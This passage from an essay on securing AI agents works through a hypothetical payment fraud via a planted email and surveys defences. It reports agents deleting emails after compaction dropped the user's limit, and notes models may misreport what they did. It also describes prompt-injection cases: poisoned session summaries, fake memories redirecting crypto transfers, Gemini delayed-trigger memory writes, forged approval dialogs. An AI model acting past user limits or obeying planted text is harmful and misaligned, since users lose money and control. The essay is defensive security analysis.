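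A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an attack, either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes failures that occur only because a conversation has moved to a model that can't read the earlier model's blocks. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a system of verifiable transcripts, points out that a conversation may have no single true history, because users regenerate replies, edit old prompts, delete messages and explore alternative branches. If Maya approved a plan and then had the assistant regenerate it, both versions of T4 would be genuine. Her approval should count only for the version she had read, and the chain would enforce this because s₅ covers the old s₄.

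*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing each prompt together with a policy and a reference to its parent, the prompt it came from. When an agent derives a new prompt, the policy can become stricter but never looser, whatever reasons the model gives. This would stop a planted document from giving the agent new permissions halfway through a task. It would not protect Maya if the policy on T1 allowed payments to any supplier account, because a payment to account B would comply.

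### A separate channel for approval

Another remedy is to record approvals outside the model's context. The harness can show the user a dialog and store the click where the model can neither read nor write it. Then neither a forged "go ahead" in the history nor a reminder that the harness mislabeled as user input affects whether the payment runs.

Claude Code gained an option of this kind on 19 October 2026. An add-on that checks tool calls can now require a person to decide, in which case only the permission dialog or the program hosting Claude Code can approve the call. If nobody is available to ask, Claude Code refuses the call. When the approval comes from the host program, Claude Code has to rely on that program to have obtained a person's agreement.

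A separate channel, such as a click on a dialog, also helps when a user turn includes text from other sources, because an add-on can't attach text to a click. Since 4 November, text that a Claude Code add-on attaches to a prompt has stayed in the user's turn. Before that, it was sent as a system message. The change gives the add-on's text less authority, but it also means that a user turn can contain words the user never typed.

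### Forged T5, genuine T4

Maya's session tests these defences differently depending on which turn is at fault. In the table, a forger can write to any history kept outside the server but has neither the secret key nor access to the dialog.

| Defence | Forged approval (T5) | Forged tool call (T6) | Genuine plan based on the planted email (T4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History kept only on the server | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
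| Chained signatures | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Removal of trailing tool calls | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Approval through a separate dialog | Stopped | Stopped, if every payment needs a click | Not stopped if Maya clicks yes |

The defences fail on T4 because the assistant really wrote it. Its signature would be valid, but would prove only that the assistant told Maya the supplier now uses account B, not that this is true. If she clicked yes in a dialog that repeated the plan, the harness would correctly record her approval, but the payment would still go to a thief.

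Signing T4 could even make matters worse if a developer let the payment tool treat signed turns as safe, because the planted email in T3 would pass the same test. A payment mandate that Maya signed for one named account would limit her approval to that account, but it would be account B if that was the account she saw.

The signed record would still be useful after the theft. *VCT* notes that conversations with AI systems have already come up as evidence in court, usually without proof that the records are authentic. With the signed record, Maya could show that account B first appeared in an email, that her assistant repeated it as fact, and that she approved the payment only after reading that reply.

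## The assistant's own earlier replies, summaries and memories

A signature can prove that the assistant wrote T4 and that nobody has changed it since. From there it is a short step to treating T4 as safe to act on:

1. Maya trusts the model.
2. The model wrote T4.
3. So Maya can trust T4.

Both premises hold in her session. Maya has reason to expect that the model will try to do what she asks, and the signature shows who wrote T4. But the conclusion also depends on a trustworthy writer's text being free of other people's influence, and that premise is false for people as well as models. If an honest bookkeeper copies an account number from a forged letter into the ledger, the money still goes to the forger, even though the bookkeeper really did write the entry.

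The assistant's repeating account B at T4 is evidence only that the model found the email believable, and the thief wrote the email to be believable. The assistant made no tool call between T3 and T4, so it did not compare account B with anything the thief could not have written, such as last month's payment to the same supplier. If it had, someone defending the argument could fairly say that the model reads critically and that its repeating the account therefore counts for something.

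A reply that looks harmless is also poor evidence that nothing influenced the model. When Lan and colleagues got a small, older model to leak data through a tool call, checks on the model's output missed 95% of the successful attacks.

### If the harness deletes the email

Suppose the harness now deletes T3 and keeps T4. It might do so to save room, since tool results are long. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment on programming problems in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as having a model summarise them, and cost less. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes an optional Claude Code setting that lets a user approve a plan and clear the context that led to it. A security filter that recognised the planted email an hour late might also delete it.

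In each case, account B's number is still in T4. While T3 was in the context, a person or program could see that the number came from an email. With T3 gone, the number first appears in T4, which is correctly marked as an assistant turn, and nothing in the context shows that it came from a stranger.

Deleting T3 doesn't raise the integrity of T4, because T4's integrity depends on what the model had read when it wrote the reply. A harness that worked out the level from the current context would find only Maya's turns and the operator's instructions, and would wrongly rank T4 high. The harness therefore has to record the level when the model writes the turn, and keep that record after the source is deleted.

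### The cost of distrusting every reply

An assistant can't simply disregard everything it wrote after reading a stranger's text. If it ignored T4, Maya's "go ahead" would refer to nothing. It would have to match the invoices again before each step, and it might pay a bill twice because it disregarded its own statement that it had paid. In a long task, most of what the assistant does builds on conclusions it reached earlier.

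Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured the harm of distrusting all memories, the short notes that some agents save for later sessions. They built 350 pairs of session histories. Both histories in a pair lead to the same claim and the same later task. In one, the user states the claim directly, so the agent should act on it. In the other, the claim comes only from a source such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant, so the agent should not act on it.

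In one part of the study, they gave seven models the saved claim and varied what came with it. These are the averages:

| What the model received | Acted when it should not have | Completed the task when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, worded to show its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, plus a general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
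| The claim, labelled as strictly as the least trusted source in the session | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, worded to show its source, with the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models acted about as often without permission as with it, which makes sense because the two cases looked identical. A general warning made them act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the cases apart. The strictest label, which results from applying Biba's rule to a whole session, reduced usefulness more than the average suggests. Nearly all of the 5.1% average came from one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored the label. The other six models completed almost none of the tasks they were permitted to do.

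The correct label prevented most of the unauthorised actions without reducing useful work. So an assistant does need its earlier replies, which is the argument for trusting them, but it shouldn't trust or distrust each reply as a whole.

### Information, record and permission

The assistant can use an earlier reply in three ways, and each needs different support.

The assistant can use T4 as information about the world, for example that the supplier's account is B. The reply is then only as reliable as its source. Zhan and colleagues label a claim by the source that establishes it, regardless of who repeated it last, so account B keeps the low standing of the email even though the assistant repeated it. If T4 also repeated the account number Maya had typed in for her landlord, that number would keep the standing of her own words.

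The assistant can also use an earlier reply as a record. T4 is excellent evidence of what it told Maya. A reply is weaker evidence of what the assistant did, because a model can write "I have paid the landlord" when the payment failed. The harness ran the tool calls, so its record of them is better evidence. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep its own log where the agent can't change it, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

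The assistant's own reply can't serve as permission. This follows from the rules on authority, but it is easy to miss when the reply only reports that permission was given. Claude Code applies the rule to conditions users set. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", a classifier in auto mode blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit in a later message. Anthropic specifies that Claude's own judgment that the condition has been met does not lift it.

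Models often combine the three uses in one sentence. Before T6, Maya's assistant might write "Continuing with the approved payment to account B." The account number is information from a thief, "continuing" refers to what the assistant has done so far, and "approved" reports a permission that only Maya could give. If a harness accepted the sentence because the assistant really had proposed this payment, it would accept the account number and the approval without checking them.

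### Do models give extra weight to their own words?

Models may trust their own earlier replies more than ordinary evidence, which would make a planted claim more dangerous in T4 than in T3. One reason to think so is that, with the forged chatbot histories described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 misused a tool only when the attacker's text was in an assistant turn.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested something closer to a plan. They used two open-source web-browsing agents, both running on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses each step based on the goal and the steps so far. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps and a separate component that carries them out. The attacker could only add text to the context that the agent had stored about its own work, which for Agent-E meant its plan. The attacker could not change the user's request, the web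 pages or the system prompt.

The team tried to make the agents send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site during 45 ordinary web tasks. Without defences, text planted in web pages and text planted in the stored context each worked more than 80% of the time. The team then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and put tags around retrieved content, with an instruction to treat it as data. In Agent-E, these two common defences sharply reduced successful attacks from web pages, even when every page the agent retrieved contained planted text, but a single change to the plan still worked 46% of the time. The corresponding attack on Browser-use's memory worked 63% of the time.

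Those rates are for additions that the attacker linked step by step to the user's task. Cruder additions succeeded less often, and having a planner helped. Text that only matched the task's topic succeeded in 20.6% of attempts on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use.

Patlan and colleagues also tested different attacker goals in a separate experiment on Agent-E. When the altered plan included an instruction to state a particular opinion, the agent did so in 70.7% of runs, or 94.7% if the wording fitted the user's task. When the instruction was to state a false fact, such as the wrong country as the most populous, the agent did so in 0% of runs, or 18.7% with fitted wording. A model is presumably less likely to repeat a false fact when it learned the right answer in training or can look it up. GPT-4o had some information about world population from its training, but Maya's assistant would have to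 check her records to find her supplier's bank account.

These results don't quite show that models favour their own words. The tags marked web pages as untrusted, and the plan was outside the tags, so the gap may only reflect where the defence was. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Patlan and colleagues report early signs that models with stronger reasoning resist such attacks better. In both this work and the chatbot study, an attacker wrote the text directly into the history, whereas in Maya's session the model wrote T4 itself. Neither study ran a direct test, which would put the same false account number in a tool result in one run and in a genuine earlier reply in another, then compare how often the model pays.

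Defences that mark outside content as data don't cover the agent's own plan, and an agent will often carry out a harmful step it finds there.

### Summaries whose sources are gone

In long sessions, compaction routinely deletes turns like T3. When the context nears its size limit, the harness has a model write a summary and replaces the earlier turns with it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that work this way. The summary is in effect another assistant reply, but the harness removes its sources after the model has read the whole context and written it.

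A model summarizing Maya's long session might plausibly write, "Supplier's bank details updated to account B. User approved payment of 4,200 euros." The first sentence no longer mentions the email, and together the two suggest that Maya approved the account, when she had only approved a plan.

Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, meaning that a saved claim loses the source information that limited how an agent may use it. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from widely used products, with seven models each. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception avoided it only because it saved none of the claims in question.

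Averaged over all combinations, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that came from a source without the necessary authority. They saved 17.8% in a form that implied more authority than the source had, and 8.2% with the limits on the source's authority intact. So when a model did save such a claim, it dropped those limits about two-thirds of the time.

Much of this loss seems to happen because the instructions don't ask the model to keep the source. When Zhan and colleagues required the model to keep the claim, it still lost the limits in about two-thirds of the claims it saved. When the instructions also asked it to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, this fell to about one in eight, which is still too many for payments.

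### A poisoned session summary

An attacker can also target the summary. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, documents such an attack on a travel assistant the team built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. With memory switched on, the service has a model summarise each session when it ends, then adds the summary to the system instructions for the same user's later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

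In the demonstration, a user gives the assistant a link to a guide to national parks. The page also contains hidden text written for the model that will later summarise the session. The assistant answers the user's question about parks normally, and the user notices nothing wrong. When the session ends, the summariser reads the whole conversation, including the page, and copies the attacker's instructions into the summary. In a later session, the assistant follows them and silently sends the user's conversation to the attacker's server.

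The page entered the context as a tool result, which has no authority. The service's own summary then carried the page's instructions into the system instructions, which gave them the operator's authority. This happened without anyone forging a turn or breaking into the memory store.

Unit 42 ran this proof of concept with Amazon's optional guardrails off. Amazon considers the problem easy to mitigate by switching on the guardrail against prompt attacks. That guardrail may well catch text like this, which has to include instructions to the summariser. The email in T3 contains no instructions, so such a filter is less likely to flag it, and a summariser working normally could include account B in its summary.

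Shared memory can spread the damage to other users. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), an earlier paper by Patlan and other colleagues, describes an attack on ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency. An attacker planted a false history through Discord, and the agent later retrieved it while serving a different user on X. The attacker could then redirect that user's transfers to the attacker's own wallet. A delay between the planting and the transfer also makes the source harder to find, because the session in which the money moves may contain nothing that a stranger wrote.

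### Limits that disappear

Compaction can also remove an instruction that should stay. Suppose Maya had added to T1, "Don't pay into any account we haven't used before." That would have ruled out T6. If the summary kept account B but dropped her sentence, the assistant would still have the thief's claim without the instruction that made it harmless.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

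The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the limit, and it was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. When the researchers repeated the limit in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the limit therefore explains much of the deletion, but keeping it in the text doesn't guarantee that the model obeys it.

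The experiment followed an incident in February 2026, when Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw assistant had deleted emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed limits and preferences in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. The test may exaggerate the loss, because the team added the limits itself and often joined several sessions on similar topics. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

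Compaction may not be the only cause. *Governance Decay* (2026) attributes the loss to deletion during compaction, but it also cites Gamage, who found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows. Gamage's explanation is that the model's attention is spread more thinly over a longer text.

The safety classifier in Claude Code has the same weakness. It blocks actions that would cross a limit the user has stated, but it rereads those limits from the transcript at each check instead of storing them as rules. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that stated the limit. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode.

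A summary written to keep a task moving tends to preserve what to do next. It is more likely to leave out where a claim came from or what the user ruled out, and both omissions leave the assistant with fewer reasons to stop.

### Keeping the source with the claim

The most direct remedy is to store a source label with each claim and keep it in every summary. Zhan and colleagues tested this end to end. One model wrote the memories, another picked out the message that best supported each one, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them.

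None in 350 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. The claims in this test also came from the wrong source but weren't worded to mislead the labelling model. Shah and Kathrotia point out that any model that assigns labels has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too. They cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore take the source from its own record of which tool call returned the text, and ignore any statement in the text about its origin.

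Under Biba's rule, a single label for a whole summary is too coarse, because one email from a stranger would make even Maya's own instructions untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted turns separately. Maya's session would then have one summary of T1 and T5 and another of T3 and T4. The assistant could still read the second summary to learn what the emails contained. If the travel assistant had worked this way, the text from the web page would have stayed out of the summary that served as system instructions.

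### Storing limits outside the summary

Wang and colleagues added a small second model that reads only the user's turns and copies any limits into a register, which the harness attaches to every summary. The register kept over 90% of the limits in all three kinds of session. With the register, a model chose the permitted one of two options in 93% to 96% of test questions. Without it, the figure was about 54%, little better than guessing. Reading the user's turns took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

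A register works only if the model follows it, and the inbox experiment shows the risk of relying on that. A deny rule applies even when the model doesn't follow the register, but someone has to be able to write the rule as code. Maya's limit on new accounts is easy to code because the harness can compare the account in a payment with a list of earlier ones, but an instruction like "Be careful with the big suppliers" is hard to code.

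Shah and Kathrotia propose extracting limits from the user's turns before any untrusted content enters the context, so that planted text can't influence them. Even then, a user may paste in a stranger's text. The register is safer if its entries can only forbid actions. An attacker who got a line into it could then obstruct Maya's work, but couldn't use it to add an account.

### Rereading the source

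A harness can keep the full transcript outside the context and store a pointer to it with each summary. Before a payment, it could look up where account B first appeared and find T3. After deletion and compaction, the context no longer showed that the number came from an email, but this lookup recovers that fact.

It doesn't show whether the number is right. If the assistant reads T3 again, it gets the same false claim, along with any instructions in the email. To check the number, the assistant would have to look at a source the thief couldn't write to, such as Maya's past payments.

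Making the transcript available may also not be enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of compaction that saved the full earlier context to a file for the agent, and this version did not consistently do better than an ordinary summary. The test measured task performance, not security, but it suggests that a harness should look up the source of a payment detail itself instead of relying on the model to open the file.

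### Discarding the tainted branch

The harness can also go back to a point before the model read the planted text and continue from there. It has to discard T3, T4, and every summary and memory written since. If a memory is kept, the claim can return in a later session.

Even rolling back a conversation may leave traces. Model servers often keep intermediate results from text they have already processed, to avoid processing it again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which results left over from a discarded branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the stored results fixed all 25 cases. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session's state across a rollback.

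Discarding context is most useful once somebody knows which text was planted, and for side trips the task doesn't need. Neither applies to Maya before the payment. No one has recognised the email as false, and the assistant has to read her inbox because she asked it to deal with her invoices. If it starts again from T2, it will read T3 again. If T6 has already run, going back removes account B from the context but doesn't return the 4,200 euros.

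## What a user's approval covers

Maya's reply at T5, "Looks good, go ahead", names no payee, sum or account. Those details come from T4, the plan the assistant wrote after reading the thief's email. On its own, T5 permits nothing in particular, so the assistant can't act on it. A developer who wants to count T5 as permission for the payment at T6 has to read it together with T4, and it then permits a payment of 4,200 euros into account B, which is what the thief wanted.

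People often answer each other like this, and it rarely does harm when the person asking also wrote the question. Here, a stranger had influenced the question the assistant asked.

### Replies that trigger an action

Google's Gemini assistant seems to have had both problems. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the first. Gemini generally didn't use certain sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and the tool that saves lasting memories about the user appeared to be one of them. Rehberger got around this by delaying the tool's use until the user's next reply. He had Gemini summarise a document containing planted text, which led Gemini to write in its own summary that it should save certain false facts if the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes". The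 user then answered what looked like a normal question, and Gemini saved the facts as if the user had asked it to.

Google rated the risk low in both likelihood and impact. Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could have spotted the false entry and deleted it.

Other actions are harder to undo. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used the same kind of delay with text planted in calendar invitations and emails. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts. In one, a later "thanks" made Gemini open the windows of the user's home. They rated 10 of the 14 as high risk or worse. They had no data on real victims, so the ratings are judgements of how easy and how harmful each attack would be.

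The team reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google's response included a classifier to filter out planted instructions and wider use of confirmations, in which Gemini asks the user before a risky operation. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events it found and asks the user to confirm. A "yes" approves deleting those three events, which the user can check against the calendar.

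A confirmation helps less if the attacker can influence the question. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up from the security company where Yair works, reports that the old delayed triggers now failed every time, but a plain "yes" still set off an action if Gemini had just asked a matching question. The researcher inferred from trial and error that Google's check allowed an action if the user's reply fitted Gemini's last output. Attackers could still make that output include a question that the user didn't notice or understand, so a user who said yes to a different question could set off the action.

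If the inference is right, Google had moved from the first reading of a "yes" to the second, which was an improvement because a stray "thanks" no longer counted as consent to something unrelated. The check still could not detect who had shaped the question. Google told SafeBreach in November 2025 that it had stopped these attacks by improving its classifier.

Maya's case is simpler in one way, because she sees everything the harness reads in T4. But it is harder to filter, because T3 contains no instructions.

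### Dialogs that misdescribe the action

Many agents ask for approval in a dialog box instead of the chat. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. A "yes" is harder to forge in a dialog box, but the user still has to rely on the text in the box, and coding agents often write that text.

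Checkmarx, a security company, showed in 2025 that an attacker can forge the approval dialog. Planted text leads the agent to describe a harmless action, and when the user approves it, a malicious command runs. Weng (2026) reports in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the vendors who were told of the attack considered it outside their current threat models and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. Their reasoning is understandable, because the prompt injection has already succeeded by the time the agent writes the false description, but vendors offer the dialog as protection in that situation.

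Someone can also alter a stored action after the user reads an accurate approval dialog but before the action runs. This is one variant of what Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, calls loopjacking, in which a person approves one operation and the software uses the approval for a materially different one. Kumar reproduced this variant in seven releases of Agno AgentOS, a platform for running agents, and in 12 versions of one set-up of LangGraph's agent server. Two measures together blocked the attacks he tested: showing the complete action, and comparing it with the approved one immediately before running it.

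Banks dealt with a similar problem earlier. Under European rules for remote payments, the code a customer enters must be tied to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues applied the idea to agents by building a gateway, a program on a separate machine that every consequential tool call must pass through. The gateway converts the call into a standard description, writes an approval card from that description, and runs only the call the user approved. The agent may add an explanation, which the card marks as untrusted.

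In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, but an attacker controls the agent and makes it add a hidden recipient. Fifteen current language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when the approval card showed the agent's own description, and all 15 refused when it showed the gateway's description. Across a wider set of attacks, the gateway's card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

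No people took part in these tests. The results show that the gateway's card contains the information an approver needs, but a person in a hurry may read it less closely than a model does.

The gateway would not have protected Maya, because a card written from T6 would match the plan she had read in T4. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action when the card describes it accurately.

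### Permission and endorsement

For T6 to be safe, T5 would have to permit a payment, which Maya has the authority to do, and also endorse account B, which so far is supported only by an email. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes endorsement as treating information as more trusted than what influenced it. Every endorsement is therefore an exception to Biba's rule, and a designer has to decide which exceptions are safe.

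Researchers first worked out the answer for secrets. Most useful programs have to release some secret information. A login page, for example, reveals whether a guessed password was right. Deliberate release of this kind is called declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call it robust if attackers can affect neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. They give a one-line example, which looks like this with simpler names:

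`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The program copies the secret z into the public variable y if x is true. An attacker who can change x decides whether the secret gets out, and one who can change z can put a different secret in its place. If the attacker can change neither, they learn no more by interfering with the program than by watching it.

The condition needs adjusting for endorsement, because the value to be endorsed comes from an untrusted source by definition. The attacker may well have chosen it, so the part left to protect is the decision. Cecchetti and colleagues' rule allows a program to endorse a value only at a point that untrusted data has not influenced the program to reach. If v is the value, d is everything that influenced the decision to endorse it, and I is the integrity level as before, then endorsing v to level ℓ requires

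$$I(d) \ge \ell$$

In Maya's session, v is account B, and d includes T4, which ranks low because of T3. Her "go ahead" therefore fails the test for an endorsement, even though it is authentic and she meant it.

Taken literally, the rule is too strict for people. The supplier's email influences anyone who reads it, so no reader could ever endorse the new account, even after phoning the supplier. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has a more usable version for agents. The value being checked may influence only whether it matches the expectation, not the expectation itself or the procedure that checks it. An attacker can then make the check fail but can't get a value of his choice through.

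A phone call to a number Maya already had would meet this standard, because the thief has no influence over who answers. Her approval doesn't meet it, because the thief supplied both the account number and, through T4, her expectation that the supplier had changed banks. Asking a second model whether a software package is the right one would also fail, because the package's name could contain text that changes the model's answer.

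*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent conversations, calls this property robust endorsement and states that it doesn't yet have a precise definition of it. Cecchetti and colleagues introduced a different condition, transparent endorsement, which lets a system endorse a value only if whoever supplied the value could read it. This stops a bidder in a sealed auction from taking a rival's encrypted bid, adding one to it and submitting the result. A system that strictly enforced transparent endorsement could still pay the thief, because he can read his own account number.

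One way to resolve the dilemma about T5 is to separate permission from endorsement. The harness can accept T5 as Maya's permission to match the invoices, pay the supplier and file the paperwork, while treating the account number as something nobody has vouched for. It then has to put a second, narrower question to her before the payment runs.

### What Maya would have to see

The harness can write the second question itself from T6 and its own records. A card for this payment might contain five lines. Account A is the one Maya has used for this supplier until now.

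| Line on the card | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay 4,200 euros to Supplier | The tool call at T6 |
| Account | B | The tool call at T6 |
| Source of the account number | An email from outside, received this morning | The harness's record of tool results |
| Earlier payments to this supplier | All to account A | Maya's bank records |
| Validity | One payment, within ten minutes | A fixed setting |

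The first two lines would not make Maya stop, because they match T4. The third adds something that T4 left out. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a similar line for agents that use a web browser. In one of its cases, a user wants to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the only button on the page, labeled "Save draft", sends 5,000 to a stranger. The approver accepts a dialog based on the button's label because it looks right. The approver refuses when shown a card that gives the action, the recipient and the amount, and marks all three as coming from the page.

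The fourth line shows Maya what to expect, and the thief had no influence over it. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since real suppliers do change banks, but it gives her a reason to call. For a new supplier, the line would be empty and she would have to check the account another way.

A designer also has to keep the thief's words out of the card. An email's sender chooses its display name, so a third line reading "Email from Supplier Accounts" would let the thief vouch for himself. The harness should describe the source in its own fixed wording and show any text from the email separately, if at all.

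Even a good card covers only one call. Suppose the assistant first proposes to update the supplier's entry in Maya's address book with account B. No money moves, so she approves. It then proposes to pay the account in the address book, and the third line of the card now names her own records as the source. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that, when a user approves actions one at a time, an action that is acceptable alone can complete a sequence the user forbade. It recommends showing the user the combined consequence. The harness could also store the original source with the address book entry, so the second card still mentions the email.

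### How carefully people read

All of this assumes that Maya reads the card. The largest published data on whether people do comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, most of which concern a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% alone is weak evidence about attention, because careful users would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

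| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by the testers but not the classifier | 6 |
| Stopped by the classifier but not the testers | 800 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

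Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not have destroyed anything of theirs. People protecting their own code or bank account have more reason to read the prompts. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, since the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in a post announcing that product as the new default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic also reports figures from real work outside the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those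 in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and users who choose manual approval may do different kinds of work.

Even if real users were three times as alert as the testers, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic considered those commands clearly dangerous, whereas Account B doesn't look dangerous at all.

The 39% rejection rate for plans probably shows that people read plans more closely than single commands, but Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected them. A programmer may well reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a wrong approach or a missed requirement. Maya's plan was sensible. Even if she had read T4 carefully, she would have found nothing wrong with matching invoices, paying a supplier and filing the paperwork.

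Anthropic still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A payment to a new account seems to warrant the same check. It is also easier to judge than a shell command, and Maya would see only a few such cards a month. It is unclear whether she would catch more than 13.6% of the bad payments, because neither the Anthropic study nor the work on approval cards tested people on payments.

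### When to ask, and for how long a "yes" lasts

If repeated prompts make users less attentive, a harness should ask only when the answer matters. That is hard for an agent that can run any command. Weng built a prototype that examines each command and prompts the user unless it classifies the command as safe. It failed to prompt for 10% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, and each of those would trigger a prompt. Adding programs to its trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through.

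Payments are much easier, because a payment has only a few fields and the harness can compare them with those of earlier payments. It could let rent go to the landlord's usual account without asking Maya, and show her a card only when an account is new. She would then rarely see a card, and each would concern something unusual.

An attacker may try to bring the tiredness back by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues examined seven agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found that none limited repeated requests within a run. Their own gateway caps pending requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, in which a simulated person gave the approvals. A harness could reduce the danger further by treating a refusal as final for that account until Maya herself raises the request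 again.

Users often respond to frequent prompts by giving broader approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Maya's equivalent would be a standing approval for payments to this supplier. If the approval named only the supplier, it would cover account B and any other account introduced in a later email.

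An approval for a payment should therefore permit only one call, with exactly the arguments on the card, and expire if nobody uses it. Without these limits, the assistant could treat "Looks good, go ahead" as approval for a new invoice from the same supplier next month. Many products don't enforce such limits. Kodathala and colleagues found eight runtimes in which they could measure how firmly an approval was tied to its action. In four of them, other software or a stored history could change what ran after the approval.

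Maya also needs more options than yes or no, because she may want to pay the invoice but not into account B. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes a third option, available in the LangChain toolkit, that lets the user edit an action's arguments before approving it. If Maya replaces account B with the account number on an old bank statement, the number comes from her, and the payment no longer depends on anything the thief wrote.

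## Plans the user has accepted

At T5, Maya approved three steps at once. Assistants often ask users to approve a whole plan because it is easier to read than a dozen separate prompts. How far a harness can rely on the plan depends on when the model wrote it.

The assistant wrote its plan at T4, after reading the thief's email, so the plan ranked low under Biba's rule and only Maya's review could make up for that. If the assistant had written the plan right after T1, before opening her inbox, its only inputs would have been Maya's request and the operator's instructions. The thief could not have influenced it, and it would have ranked high even if Maya never looked at it.

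### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a planner turns the user's request into a list of steps before the agent reads any outside content, and an ordinary program then runs the steps. The language model still handles steps that need it, such as summarising an email, but it can't skip or change any of them.

For Maya's request, the plan might look like this:

```
for each invoice in the inbox:
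    match it to an order
    pay(payee=invoice.supplier, account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
    file it
```

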